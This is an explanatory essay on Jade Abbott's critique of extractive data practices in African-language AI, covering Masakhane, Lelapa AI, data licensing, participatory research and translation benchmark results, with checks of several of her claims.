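# Jade Abbott on data sovereignty and extractive data practices in African language AI

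## Jade Abbott, her organisations and the shortage of African language data

Jade Abbott is a South African machine-learning engineer in Johannesburg. She co-founded Masakhane, a research community for African languages, and Lelapa AI, a company that sells software for them. Both work on natural language processing (NLP), the computer methods behind translation, transcription and chatbots. Abbott criticises how her industry gets its data, comparing the taking of language data to the mining of Africa's minerals. She wants the people who create the data to control it and benefit from it.

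Critics use the term data extraction when a developer takes language data from a community that has no say in its use and no share in the earnings. The academic equivalent is parachute research, in which outsiders collect data in a community and leave without giving local people credit, control or lasting benefit. Benefit-sharing means returning part of the value created from data to the people it came from, as money, paid work or tools they can use.

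Data sovereignty is a broader idea, the authority of a people or country over how anyone collects, stores, uses or sells its data. It depends on hardware as well as law. In InfoQ's May 2025 podcast *How to Build Effective LLMs*, Abbott said that Europe's privacy rules are fine for Europe because it has plenty of its own data centres. In *Ecologies and Economics of Language AI in Practice*, her April 2025 talk at the QCon London software conference, she said that until recently Africa had only three data centres where anyone could get access to the chips that AI needs.

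### From a software consultancy to Masakhane

Abbott took both her degrees in computer science at the University of Pretoria and began working on language through commercial programming. In an interview for the series *Working AI*, she described an early project for Kalido, a startup that matches people with jobs. The software had to match somebody who needs a website with a JavaScript developer, though the two descriptions share no words, and she had little data and hardly any literature to draw on. By 2020 she was a senior machine-learning engineer at Retro Rabbit, a Johannesburg consultancy. Her interest is also personal, as she told TechCabal in *Lelapa AI's Jade Abbott is building AI that speaks African languages* that she grew up "without being able to speak our own languages".

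She founded Masakhane with Laura Martinus, another South African, in 2019. Some sources give earlier dates. The biography on QCon London's *Speaker* page has 2017, MIT Technology Review's 2024 profile has 2018, and Abbott herself told the QCon audience "2018 or so". But *Masakhane* (∀, Orife and colleagues, 2020), the group's own first paper, places the founding at the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, an annual African machine-learning gathering. (The ∀ stands for the whole community as first author; Abbott and Martinus are both listed.) Kathleen Siminyu, who helped to bring that year's Indaba to Nairobi, gave the same account on Practical AI's *AI in Africa*.

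The earlier dates probably refer to events before the project began. MIT Technology Review reports that Abbott presented a paper on translating African languages at the 2017 Indaba. In *Towards Neural Machine Translation for African Languages* (2018), she and Martinus thanked the Indaba's organisers because they would never have met without the event. Deep Learning Indaba's *Together We Build* (2019) records that "Masakhane", isiZulu for "we build together", was the slogan of the 2018 Indaba before it became the name of a research group.

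Abbott and Martinus came to Nairobi with a notebook, a document of ready-to-run code. A newcomer could enter a language code, run the program on a free online processor and have a first translation model within an hour or two, without a degree or an expensive computer. By February 2020, ∀ and colleagues counted 144 participants from 17 African countries and two others, with published results for 28 African languages. Membership has since passed 2,000, according to *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), and the work has spread from translation to speech and other tasks, with speakers of the languages taking part in the research.

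The volunteers, whom Abbott remembers as a "vagabond group of researchers", had registered a foundation by early 2022. The Masakhane African Languages Hub followed in April 2025. The Hub is collecting data in 50 languages and aims for 500 hours of speech in each, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). The Gates Foundation, Google.org and Microsoft's AI for Good Lab have joined Masakhane in LINGUA Africa, a separate scheme that offers money and computing to language projects.

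### Lelapa AI and its investors

Abbott told the QCon audience that she had found funding Masakhane so painful that a group of its people founded a startup, which moved faster. They founded the company, Lelapa AI, in 2022. Her co-founders include Pelonomi Moiloa, the chief executive, and the academics Vukosi Marivate, Benjamin Rosman and George Konidaris. MIT Technology Review called Abbott the chief operating officer, which appears to be a mistake. In late November 2026, Lelapa AI's *The Team Building the Future of Resource-Efficient AI* listed her as chief technology officer, the title she uses herself.

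Lelapa's main product is Vulavula, which means "to talk" in Xitsonga. Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *Lelapa AI eyes faster, ambitious growth* that it turns multilingual call-centre conversations into text that a client's English-language systems can search and analyse, and that its customers are contact centres in telecoms and finance. Investors put in $2.5 million according to *Repatriating Talent*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, or $2.7 million in February 2023 according to the company's recruitment text in OfferZen's *About Lelapa AI*. The investors include Mozilla Ventures, the Africa-focused fund Atlantica Ventures and Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior AI researchers. In April 2025 Abbott said that the seed money was nearly spent and that the company was raising a Series A, the next round of venture capital.

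So Abbott has a commercial stake in how data is licensed. The Esethu License, which she and several Lelapa colleagues helped write, charges foreign companies for commercial use but waives the fee for African companies such as Lelapa. Moiloa told Mzekandaba that models had improved in certain local languages where their developers had access to data. If that is right, Lelapa benefits from a rule that makes the data more expensive for foreign competitors.

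This does not make the argument for the rule bad. Lelapa also bears costs that a company relying on scraped text avoids. Abbott explained on the InfoQ podcast that, for a call-centre product, Lelapa hires former call-centre agents and pays other people to phone them, because real recordings are private. Still, when she says that creators of African data should earn from it, she is speaking partly as an employer of such creators and partly as a buyer of their work.

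### What a model needs from a language

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text from what came before, and a procedure adjusts the values to reduce its errors. The model can learn only the grammar and vocabulary that its training text contains. A translation model usually learns from sentences paired with their translations. Abbott says this has traditionally required at least 100,000 pairs, though Masakhane researchers have shown that a few thousand good ones can help a great deal. A transcription system needs recordings paired with their transcripts.

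English text cannot simply replace the missing African language data. Lelapa adapted two models to the same tasks, a large one trained on English and a much smaller one trained from scratch on Swahili and other African languages. Abbott said on the podcast that the smaller model did far better, though she gave no scores. The result suggests that a model gains most from text in the target language or a related one.

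A low-resource language has little digital text or speech and few tools or funded researchers, however many people speak it. IsiZulu has 11 million speakers, by Abbott's figure, and more of these resources than most African languages. But when she and her colleagues asked ChatGPT to count to ten in isiZulu, it began with English numbers with a prefix added, "Ku-one, Ku-two".

OpenAI has long since fixed the fault in that example. A 2026 paper that Abbott co-wrote, listed on the ACL Anthology's page *Jade Abbott*, tested machine translation of science writing in six African languages, including isiZulu. Two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored higher than every open model. On single sentences, GPT-5.4 scored 68.3 on an automatic quality measure, against 67.3 for the best open model after extra training. The gap was wider on whole documents, at 48.3 against 44.0. So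 the large American companies can now handle some African languages, but six is a small part of more than 2,000.

### Why so little of it is written down

Abbott begins her explanation of the shortage with colonial rule. She said on the InfoQ podcast that colonisers in several countries imposed English, French or Portuguese. Schools gave children detention or expelled them for speaking their own languages, and the authorities imprisoned people for publishing in them. People had little incentive to write these languages down, let alone digitise the texts.

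She named no cases or dates, and punishment is unlikely to be the only cause, because the incentives are the same where nobody is punished. Siminyu observed that Kenyan parents would rather their children improve their English, since it can get them a job. ∀ and colleagues add that few people fund work on African languages. Much of the existing material is in closed journals and private collections, and some of it has never been digitised. Abbott and Martinus had similarly complained in 2019 that existing resources were "scattered and difficult to obtain and discover".

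AI developers get much of their training text from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), from the Data Science for Social Impact laboratory at the University of Pretoria, reports that only 0.057% of the archive's pages are in an African language. But the archive's automatic language labels cover only 28 African languages and are often wrong. If software labels a Hausa page as Arabic, a developer looking for Hausa won't find it.

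To find out how often this happens, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, asked volunteers to mark web text in languages they know, covering 109 languages and varieties, and ran eight popular language detectors on it. No detector did well across every kind of text, partly because for many languages the detectors have learned from little except religious writing. Earlier tests, which mostly used clean prose, had made the detectors look better than they were. Because the volunteers' text came from pages that existing detectors had already picked out, the test could easily have missed the worst failures.

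Other text was online but had not been collected. At the Pretoria laboratory's request, 85 contributors in 19 countries suggested 700 web addresses in 34 languages for Common Crawl to visit. The laboratory reports that the late-2025 crawl then gained 343,000 African-language pages and that the number in Setswana nearly quadrupled. Including existing open collections, the laboratory has now gathered 18.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 256 languages.

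This is still very little compared with the trillions of tokens that developers use to train general-purpose models. Afrikaans and Kiswahili alone make up about half of the African total, while 173 languages have fewer than a million tokens each. Better labels and more crawling may help a lot with Hausa or Setswana, but for most of those 173 languages, somebody will probably have to create the data.

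### Abbott's figures against the measured ones

"There is no African data online," Abbott told a questioner at QCon, adding that none of it is digitised. Taken literally, this is false, since she and Martinus trained their own 2019 models on public datasets. But she was explaining why Lelapa had to create its data, and there may well have been nothing online for that purpose, since web archives don't contain transcribed phone calls from Johannesburg. The literal claim also weakens her own case, because foreign companies could not take African data from the internet if there were none there.

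Her figures for English are further off. At QCon she said English made up 89% of the internet, and on the podcast a month later she said "98 or some other large percentage", possibly more. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) shows English on 49.3% of websites in January 2025, shortly before she spoke, and on no more than 63.6% in any January since 2015.

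Even that may be too high. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that English accounts for about 20% of web pages, barely ahead of Chinese. In *MAIN PROJECT-ENGLISH@WEB*, it argues that W3Techs heavily favours English by counting sites without accounting for the many that carry several languages. OBDILCI's figure is also an estimate, because nobody can count the languages of more than 40 billion pages. Both figures are far below 89%.

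Her broader point still holds after the correction. Whether English makes up a fifth of the web or half of it, African languages' share rounds to zero, and the 0.057% figure is stronger evidence for her point than any number she used.

### Her early case for open data

In her *Working AI* interview, published on 9 September 2020, Abbott described Masakhane as "completely open source, open research, open data". It had just over 150 members at the time. Publishing everything was a sensible answer to the problem as she and Martinus then saw it, which was that researchers could not find each other's data.

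Masakhane is a project by Africans and for Africans, but nobody had asked permission to use the data in its first big dataset. The notebook from Nairobi relied on this dataset, JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses texts that paired English with 101 African languages. Somebody had scraped the texts from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. After a year or two, Siminyu recalled, the Jehovah's Witnesses had the dataset taken down, saying they had not known of it and had never given permission. Masakhane members spent months asking them to release it, and had still not received an answer when Siminyu spoke.

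By 2025 Abbott had changed her position. She told the QCon audience that open data raises a question of ownership that open code does not, because many people contribute to a dataset besides those who compile it. An open licence lets anyone reuse a dataset, in many cases for profit, with few or no conditions. The Esethu License gives researchers that freedom but denies it to foreign companies that will not pay, a clear departure from the "completely open" project she described in 2020.

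## Her argument that language data is taken like a mineral

In her QCon London talk, Abbott compared taking data to mining. She said foreign companies dig gold, platinum and cobalt out of Africa, refine them elsewhere, build them into products and sell the products back to Africans, keeping the biggest markups. Data "is a mineral in many ways", she said, because developers build AI from it, and most of them find it and take it.

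The connection is partly physical, because AI chips contain minerals. Abbott had already told the audience about the wars around mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An African country could supply ore for the chips and text for the models, then pay foreign companies to use the resulting AI systems. She gave no figures for how much of the profit from either trade leaves the continent.

Abbott said that developers sometimes make a fuss about staying on the right side of the law and get lawyers to back them up. She mentioned accusations that OpenAI and others stole art and literature. Her point seems to be that taking data can be legal and still unfair, which is reasonable, since a court decides only whether a company broke the law. But she said "I don't know how we fight that" about companies with enough lawyers, and she named no case about text in an African language.

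When an audience member asked how to persuade people who care mostly about money, Abbott replied that a market in data already exists. She described deals in which data owners let a developer use their data in return for a payment or a cheaper service, and neither side talks about the deal. When one model is better than another, she wonders whether its developer curated the data well or made a deal with someone. If she is right, developers can hardly say that language data has no price. But she named no deal, and by her own account these were "high suspicions". Even a proven deal might do little for a language's speakers, because a publisher could sell its archive and keep the money.

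### Data centres and data sovereignty

Abbott said that many poorer countries are bringing refining closer to the mine so that local people benefit, and that data needs something similar. In AI, the equivalent of a refinery is a data centre that houses the processors used to train models. On the InfoQ podcast, she asked what happens to Africa's data sovereignty when those processors are on another continent.

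She left the question open, but part of the answer is clear. An African developer who rents processors abroad has to copy the data to a foreign machine, where foreign courts can order access to it and an African regulator may struggle to enforce its rules. So a good privacy law protects people less if their data has to leave the country to be used.

Building more data centres is slow because they need steady power and water. According to Abbott, 43% of the continent lacks consistent electricity. Johannesburg has had scheduled power cuts of four hours at a time. A foreign company might also own a local data centre, so building one would not guarantee local control. Lelapa has tried to reduce the hardware it needs. It trained a small language model named Inkuba, after the isiZulu word for a dung beetle, an insect that moves loads many times its own weight. Abbott said the model did comparatively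 well on some tasks against much larger models.

### Ubuntu and reciprocity

Abbott ended the talk with ubuntu, an African philosophy that she summed up as "I am through you". In ubuntu, a thing's value depends on its effect on other people, and she wants technology that starts from compassion, reciprocity and shared responsibility. Lelapa calls this "Ubuntu punk", a hopeful answer to the grim futures of cyberpunk fiction. Moiloa (2023), in *Lelapa AI Zines*, introduced the booklet that coined the term. For language data, reciprocity would presumably mean that a company that gains from people's language owes them something in return, even if no contract requires it.

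The appeal to ubuntu is attractive but vague. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) argues that writers on AI ethics often praise ubuntu's values without showing what anyone should do differently. Abbott's few remarks at QCon are open to the same criticism, although her data licence is a practical attempt to give something back.

Ubuntu is more useful on consent. Privacy law usually lets each person decide about their own data, but what one person gives away can affect others. In the relational view, as Afrika Techno Policy describes it, individual permission alone cannot justify data extraction, and the group needs some collective oversight. This fits language well, because an isiZulu speaker who agrees to be recorded can't consent for the other 11 million speakers.

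Some of the writers whom Afrika Techno Policy discusses want a data commons, in which people look after data together and nobody treats it as a commodity. This conflicts with Abbott's view that African organisations should build businesses on creating and licensing data. Supporters of either position can appeal to ubuntu, so the philosophy doesn't settle whether anyone should sell language data.

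### OpenAI and the question "general for whom?"

Abbott attributes the neglect of African languages to commercial incentives. When companies decide what to build, they consider how many people speak a language and how much money those speakers have. AI startups therefore concentrate on five or six languages, she said, which leaves out about half of the world's people. She finds this hard to reconcile with the industry's promises to transform education and health care, since a tool can't teach people in a language it doesn't support.

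On the podcast, she applied the same criticism to artificial general intelligence, the industry's term for a system that can do most things a person can. She asked, "General for whom?", given that developers train mostly on English and Western text. Lelapa builds tools for particular jobs instead. She told TechCentral in April 2024 that there was not enough data for a tool that works everywhere.

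Abbott criticises OpenAI by name, and her best-known example is ChatGPT counting "Ku-one, Ku-two" in isiZulu. NextBillion's *This Company Is Building AI for African Languages* (2023) describes her giving ChatGPT this counting test in Johannesburg, then asking it to translate some isiZulu sentences into English. It did badly at both. At QCon she suggested that OpenAI had fixed the counting out of embarrassment after her team made a public fuss.

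The example is good evidence that developers neglected isiZulu, but poor evidence that they extracted data from its speakers. A model that puts an isiZulu prefix on English numbers has probably seen very little isiZulu, so its developer can't have taken much. A company can take a little data without asking and still build a bad product from it, but the worse ChatGPT was at isiZulu, the weaker the case that it was built by extracting African data.

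Lelapa ran a more careful test early in 2023. In *Comparing Africa-centric Models to OpenAI's GPT3.5*, Abbott, Dossou and Mbuya first had models pick out names, places and dates in isiZulu text. GPT-3.5 scored 87 and the best Africa-centred model scored 91.5, on a 100-point scale that penalises both misses and false positives. Another African model, AfroLM, scored 86.3 with 236 million parameters, compared with GPT-3.5's 175 billion.

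GPT-3.5 failed at translating between isiZulu and English. It scored about 0 in both directions on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. A model called M2M100 scored 21.2 into isiZulu and 38.0 into English. One isiZulu sentence said that more could be done to help people in an industry, and GPT-3.5 translated it as something about using plant material. On a second measure, which compares strings of letters, the post lists 0.13 and 0.22 for GPT-3.5 and 51.2 and 55.5 for M2M100. GPT-3.5's figures are almost certainly on a scale from 0 to 1, so they equal about 13 and 22 out of 100, still far below M2M100's.

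### Who built M2M100

Abbott showed the plant-material translation again at QCon, where she described M2M100 as a model "trained by Masakhane" with a focus on African data. This is wrong about the base model, which Fan, Bhosale and colleagues built at Facebook AI, now part of Meta, and described in *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation* (2020). It covers 100 languages, including isiZulu, and they trained it on 7.5 billion sentences, most of them mined from the web by software. The Lelapa post that Abbott co-wrote in 2023 had correctly said that the model was not specific to Africa.

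The mistake is easy to understand. Adelani, Alabi and colleagues (2022), in *A Few Thousand Translations Go A Long Way!*, a Masakhane paper that Abbott co-wrote, gave M2M100 extra training on African news. Angela Fan, who led the Facebook work, also co-wrote the Masakhane paper and is listed there under both organisations.

The correction matters for her argument because she used M2M100 to show what people get when Africans build models around African data. In fact, a large American company built the model, largely from mined web text, and then gave it away. Masakhane's careful translations improved that existing model.

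### What she has said about Google and Meta

*AI often mangles African languages*, a feature for *Science* (Ravindran, 2023), quotes Abbott saying that Google Translate had reached a reasonable standard in some African languages after much pushing by people from Masakhane. She said that Meta's translation model for 200 languages, released in 2022, did badly in some of the African languages it was supposed to cover. She worried that the publicity would make funders think the problem was solved, leaving small African startups such as her own without money.

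Both companies cover far more than five or six languages. Meta's project includes 55 African languages, according to TechCabal's *How Google wants to teach AI Africa's 2,000 languages* (2026). African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026) reports that Google launched WAXAL, an open dataset in 21 African languages, in February 2026. Google's competitors can use this data too, so publishing it is rather different from mining.

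Commercial motives may still explain why this is happening now. In the AI Now Institute's *linguistic diversity* (2026), the researcher Chenai Chair recalls arguing five years earlier that technology companies care about profitable markets. She says linguistic diversity has suddenly become fashionable because the market is opening up. If so, companies are adding languages where they see money to be made, and the smallest languages may go unsupported for a long time.

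### Where the comparison with mining breaks down

Data extraction, unlike exporting cobalt from Congo, doesn't deprive anyone of the material itself. If an American company copies a Setswana news article, a company in Botswana can still train on it the next day.

People whose text is copied can lose a sale, because a developer that already has a copy has little reason to pay for one. If the developer's product then takes over the local market, local companies lose customers too. The scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias define "data colonialism" in terms of value. CASTAC, an anthropology blog, quotes their phrase "the continuous extraction of economic value from human life through data". Their definition applies even when the original text stays where it was, as long as the money goes elsewhere. This is also the more convincing reading of Abbott, because her complaint about minerals was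 mainly about who gets the markup.

She pointed out another difference, that "unlike minerals, we are the creators of data." This helps her case for payment, because people who record or translate sentences have worked to produce the data, while a country's claim to its ore depends on where somebody drew a border. People can also make more data when the old supply runs out, which is why Lelapa pays them to create it. But this argument supports paying the people who did the work much more strongly than it supports paying everyone who speaks the language.

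The comparison also makes language sound like a mineral deposit. CASTAC (2026) warns that AI developers who treat datasets as stores of culture repeat an old European idea of language as a fixed system, when it is something that happens between people. Abbott seems to have some sympathy with this view. She told *Science* that Masakhane's way of working had turned data from something people scrape into "this beautiful area of creation".

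### Permission, money and quality

In her talk, Abbott makes three complaints: developers don't ask permission, they don't share the proceeds, and their products serve Africans badly. A company could fix any one of these without fixing the others.

Product quality has improved the most. Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues (2026) had professional translators put plain-language summaries of 230 scientific papers into six African languages for *AfriScience-MT*, the co-authored test of science translation mentioned earlier. The collection has 7,605 English sentences, and the researchers used part of it to test machine translation in both directions. The best open system was NLLB-1.3B with extra training on the new data. NLLB-1.3B is a version of the Meta model that Abbott criticised in 2023.

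| Model | Average, all six languages | English to isiZulu | isiZulu to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.3 | 66.2 | 68.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 68.0 | 65.9 | 68.4 |
| NLLB-1.3B, after extra training | 67.3 | 66.0 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.4 | 64.6 | 68.3 |

These scores come from COMET, a neural network that uses the original sentence, the machine's translation and a human translation to predict how highly a human judge would rate the machine's version. The test used a variant for African languages, which Li and Wang (2025), in *SSA-COMET*, trained on more than 63,000 human judgements of translated news. A score of 68 does not mean that 68% of the sentences are right, and a gap of one point is small.

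COMET can also give a high score to a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. Abdulmumin and colleagues checked how many strings of letters the models' output shared with the human translations, and found that three open models had scored well for this reason. The check did not change the main rankings, but no panel of native-speaking scientists rated the output.

Even so, Abbott's 2024 doubts about general tools now look too pessimistic, at least for these six languages. From English into Amharic, GPT-4o scored only 52.7, but GPT-5.4 scored 66.6. The commercial models had ten sample translations in each prompt for these results. Without them, GPT-5.4 averaged 65.0, slightly below Meta's model before any extra training.

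The complaint about quality persists. GPT-5.4's score for translating English into isiZulu drops to 42.5 on whole documents, and more than three quarters of the accuracy errors in the commercial models' document translations are mistranslations, often of technical terms. In April 2026 Lelapa AI reported that performance on AfroBench, a broader test of language models, still varies a lot with how much data a language has online.

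Better translation is not evidence that OpenAI asked anyone before it trained on their isiZulu. It is also unclear whom a developer should ask. The owner of a text is often a publisher or a church, whose wishes may not reflect those of the language's speakers. Masakhane learned this when it lost the Jehovah's Witnesses texts it had used without permission. Cashdan (2025), in *Pan-African Masakhane Initiative hindered by gatekeeping*, treats that loss as a case of strict copyright blocking research for the public benefit. A rule against all copying without permission would probably hurt volunteers more than OpenAI, which can afford licences and lawyers.

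Sometimes the speakers' own organisation has allowed companies to use its data. Ravindran reports that Masakhane debated the risk of misuse but kept its data open, partly to make it easier for large companies to work on its members' languages. Google and Meta then used that data. They may owe Masakhane's contributors something out of fairness, but they did not take those datasets without permission.

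Better products probably strengthen the complaint about money, because a chatbot that speaks good isiZulu can earn more from isiZulu speakers. It is harder to say how much the creators of the data should get. If developers paid per web page, people who write in African languages would receive almost nothing, because their pages make up such a tiny share of the total. The better argument for a larger payment is that the product could not work in isiZulu at all without this text.

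Abbott hopes for more than payment, and told *Science* that she would love to see these tools "owned by the communities that speak the languages rather than by the West". Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty* similarly aims for African languages to thrive online under local ownership and control. The three best systems for sentence translation in AfriScience-MT all came from American companies.

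AfriScience-MT's translators agreed to their pay after learning how the researchers would use the work, but Abdulmumin and colleagues acknowledge that this was "a one-time payment, not an ongoing benefit". They are releasing the data openly and warn that companies may exploit it commercially.

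## Research with speakers in place of parachute research

The AfriScience-MT translators at least knew what their work was for, whereas speakers may never learn what became of their data after parachute research. The term comes from the field, not from Abbott. Masakhane tells visiting academics on its website that it does not support parachute research from the Global North and that its members are "not just annotators or translators".

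Abbott has talked more about the alternative, participatory research, in which speakers of a language help set the questions, make the data and judge the results, and share authorship. In April 2020 she presented Masakhane at AfricaNLP, an academic workshop on African languages. According to AI4D's *Masakhane Machine Translation for Africa* (2020), the group's goals included working out how people scattered across a continent can do research together, so that other communities could copy the method. She and her colleague Bonaventure Dossou later discussed participatory research and collective authorship in *Making machines learn Fon and other African languages* (2021), an episode of the linguistics podcast Lingthusiasm.

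### What speakers lose at each stage

In parachute research, outsiders choose the question, so speakers lose the chance to ask for something they need. Nekoto, Kreutzer and colleagues (2022), in *Participatory Translations of Oshiwambo*, describe Namibians who are not fluent in English and rely on middlemen, some possibly corrupt, to interpret contracts. Software that translated contracts could help them, but a researcher abroad who picks a task because the data already exists is unlikely to think of it.

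When outsiders collect text in a language they can't read, they can't check it. The same paper mentions a public dataset whose supposed translations into Oshikwanyama, a dialect of Namibia's Oshiwambo language, are in German. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020), a Masakhane paper that Abbott co-wrote, adds that such collectors often don't know where to find texts or translators.

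Researchers at African institutions also get little authorship credit. Of 2,695 author affiliations at the five major NLP conferences in 2018, five were African. In *Decolonizing NLP for “Low-resource Languages”*, Ògúnrẹ̀mí, Nekoto and Samuel complain that big technology companies make African language communities "the 'researched' not the researchers". Missing out on authorship hurts careers, since academics get jobs and grants on the strength of their publications.

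Speakers can lose out whether researchers charge for the data or release it for free. Many Africans can't afford to use data behind a paywall, while the companies with the most money and computing power are best placed to profit from free data.

The last loss occurs when speakers use the system. Researchers who don't speak a language usually judge a system by automatic scores, so they can mistake a bad translation system for a good one and leave speakers with it.

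Most of this account comes from people who campaign against the practice, and they name few projects. *Consultative engagement of stakeholders toward a roadmap for African language technologies* (Siminyu, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) reports that African curators accuse large corporations "such as Facebook" of exploitative data collection, but it identifies no dataset. The German "Oshikwanyama" is better evidence, but only of carelessness.

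### Masakhane's alternative

Nekoto and colleagues (2020) divide machine translation into five roles. Content creators produce the original text and translators translate it. Curators choose what goes into a dataset and check its quality. Language technologists train the model, and evaluators tell them what it gets wrong. For English and French, people fill all these roles and each makes the others' work easier, because better translation leads to more text, which improves translation further. In May 2020, Luo had 4.2 million speakers but no Wikipedia articles, so this process could hardly start.

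The proposed remedy is to fill the roles with people who speak the language or come from where it is spoken. Where this is impossible, outsiders and speakers should at least teach each other. Ordinary crowdsourcing doesn't go far enough, because the crowd supplies data but has no say in what happens next.

Masakhane let anyone join without qualifications. It recruited at the Deep Learning Indaba, at universities and on Twitter, and had more than 400 participants within a year. They met online every week and voted on the agenda. Nobody had a fixed role, so a person who joined to translate school materials could learn to train models. In a voluntary survey, 86.5% said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators, but only 37 people answered, and those who had got little from the group were probably less likely to do so.

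The connections led to data that an outsider would have struggled to find. A translator at South Africa's parliament helped a technologist get parliamentary translations that were officially public but buried in internal tools. Nigerian members translated their own writing, including undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo.

The group published 46 benchmarks, each a trained translation model with its test score, covering more than 30 African languages. Members chose the languages they cared about. Most of the models were trained on JW300, the Jehovah's Witnesses collection, so much of the training text was still missionary writing.

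### What the human evaluation found

Eleven members then volunteered to check translations in nine languages, a number the paper's abstract rounds up to a third of the total. They corrected 707 machine translations in ten days, often with help from family or friends. The sentences came from a COVID-19 survey and TED talks, which tested how well models trained on religious text translated other subjects.

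The automatic scores were misleading. The Igbo and Yoruba models were each trained on about 415,000 sentences and had BLEU scores of 34.9 and 38.6 on the religious test. When the researchers compared the COVID translations with the speakers' corrections, Yoruba scored 85.9 and Igbo 11.9. Dendi, a smaller language, fell from 22.3 to 0.3.

Nekoto and colleagues attribute the Igbo result to dialects, because the model mixed them and the evaluator had to settle on one. But the COVID survey had only 39 sentences, and one evaluator may correct much more heavily than another. The two people who checked the same Hausa translations agreed only modestly.

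The scores are now out of date, but the case for asking speakers is as strong as it was. *Charting the Landscape of African NLP* (2025) describes a surge of research since then, and the commercial models in AfriScience-MT are far more capable than anything Masakhane trained in 2020.

### Shared authorship

Masakhane's paper on participatory research, like the group's first paper, lists "∀", for the whole community, before its dozens of named authors, some of whom have no formal training in research. The published conference record omits the symbol and starts with Nekoto, so people who cite the paper from that record credit an individual first.

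Under the rules in Masakhane's *Authorship*, anyone who contributes data, code, an evaluation or an account of their lived experience is invited to be an author, as is anyone who recruits and coordinates participants. Masakhane contrasts these rules with Harvard Medical School's stricter ones. Somebody who translated 40 sentences may not be able to defend a paper's statistics, and an author should arguably be able to answer for the paper. But the research also depends on such contributors, since without the people who could read Dendi, nobody would have known that the Dendi model was useless.

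### The Oshiwambo workshop

About half of Namibians speak Oshiwambo, but English is the only official language and the dominant one at work. Nekoto and colleagues, including Abbott, wanted to build a translation dataset and reconnect younger speakers with the language. They recruited eleven people aged 22 to 41 who were students or unemployed, and paid them a daily rate. The participants chose their own leader and worked for seven days, with a rest day in the middle.

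The method was a kind of game. The group discussed a word until they agreed on how to write and use it, phoning an elder or a language teacher if they couldn't agree. Then each person had two minutes to write as many sentences as possible with a given word, and the fastest writers won prizes. Participants translated their own sentences into English. One day, veterans of the independence war came to answer questions about traditional customs.

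They wrote about 13,000 sentences in Oshindonga, one of the two dialects with a standard written form, and the team had revised 5,419 of them by the time of the paper. The researchers trained several models on these and 1,000 sentences from another project. Facebook's M2M100 scored 0.35 on Oshindonga before the extra training and 24.2 after it. Given a sentence about respecting elders and living long, the original model repeated "Thou shalt speak to the wicked" twice. The retrained model's translation was nearly right, but it had "parents" instead of "elders". The test was fairly easy because its sentences were short and came from the same workshop as the training data.

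The workshop cost about $2,600, or roughly 50 cents for each revised sentence. Nekoto and colleagues present this as cheap, comparing it with a Bible translation that costs about $20 a verse, though they leave out months of preparation. The low cost is less attractive for the workers, because food, lodging, the venue and other listed expenses took about three quarters of the budget. If that list is complete, about $640 remained for wages and prizes, or about $14 per person per day.

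The researchers called the participants co-owners of the data. They said participants should have the power to decide how it is used and receive a share of any future payment in proportion to the number of sentences they wrote. But the participants are not among the paper's five authors and appear only in the acknowledgements. Under Masakhane's own rules, contributing data should have earned them an invitation to be authors. Perhaps they declined, or perhaps co-owning the dataset seemed enough.

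In 2022 the team was still deciding how to share the data. Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025), including Abbott, explain in *The Esethu Framework* that the team could not release it because no African-centred licence existed that would benefit the data's creators. Withholding the data protected participants from uncompensated use, but it also prevented them from receiving licence fees and other researchers from building on the work. Abbott and her colleagues later wrote a licence to fill this gap.

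### The 2023 interviews

Abbott is the second author of the 2023 stakeholder study, and she and Kathleen Siminyu conducted its interviews. They spoke to 12 people, including writers, linguists, dataset curators and entrepreneurs, and offered all of them authorship. Most accepted and helped edit the paper.

The curators wanted speakers to decide what content represents them, who may build tools from it and when it should be deleted. They also wanted regulation requiring outside collectors to train in participatory methods and hold workshops with speakers before gathering data. Siminyu and colleagues recommend a practical toolkit for ethical data curation, more money for creating datasets, and computing courses for linguists and journalists so they can work with engineers.

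They also recommend licensing and funding that would support legal cases against foreign corporations that use open African data. Such cases would be difficult under an open licence, which gives companies permission to use the data unless they break its terms.

Siminyu and colleagues admit that their interviewees may not represent the whole community. The researchers found interviewees largely through Masakhane, interviewed them in English and reported only on people likely to develop the technology. Potential users, such as farmers, could want something else.

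### Who can afford to take part

Masakhane's 2020 benchmarks and evaluations depended on volunteers. Masakhane made volunteering easier by sharing meeting notes and letting people choose their own hours. Volunteers still needed a device, electricity, an internet connection and free time. Most respondents to the 2020 survey were undergraduates.

The problem also affects which languages get attention. Siminyu and colleagues point out that the people who use a language online are a small and often richer share of its speakers, and that volunteer annotation doesn't reach an adequate scale. Their linguists added that being bilingual does not make somebody a translator. Ògúnrẹ̀mí and colleagues want funders to treat language workers as professionals and pay them. The Oshiwambo project partly did this by providing wages, meals and a workplace, but it still required good English and computer skills.

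### Who speaks for a language

Involving speakers in research still leaves open who may give permission on behalf of their language. The younger Oshiwambo participants had what the researchers called "a diluted knowledge" of the language, and wrote simpler sentences than their elders would have. In response, the team consulted elders and proposed working with them on harder texts.

Older and younger speakers may also disagree about whether to digitise their language. Chenai Chair, who leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, told the AI Now Institute that younger people sometimes want to do so to feel closer to their families, while older relatives say "absolutely not". Patriarchal customs can also keep women out of data collection. Chair suggests involving village leaders and state-recognised language councils, and says the project should not go ahead if people are not interested.

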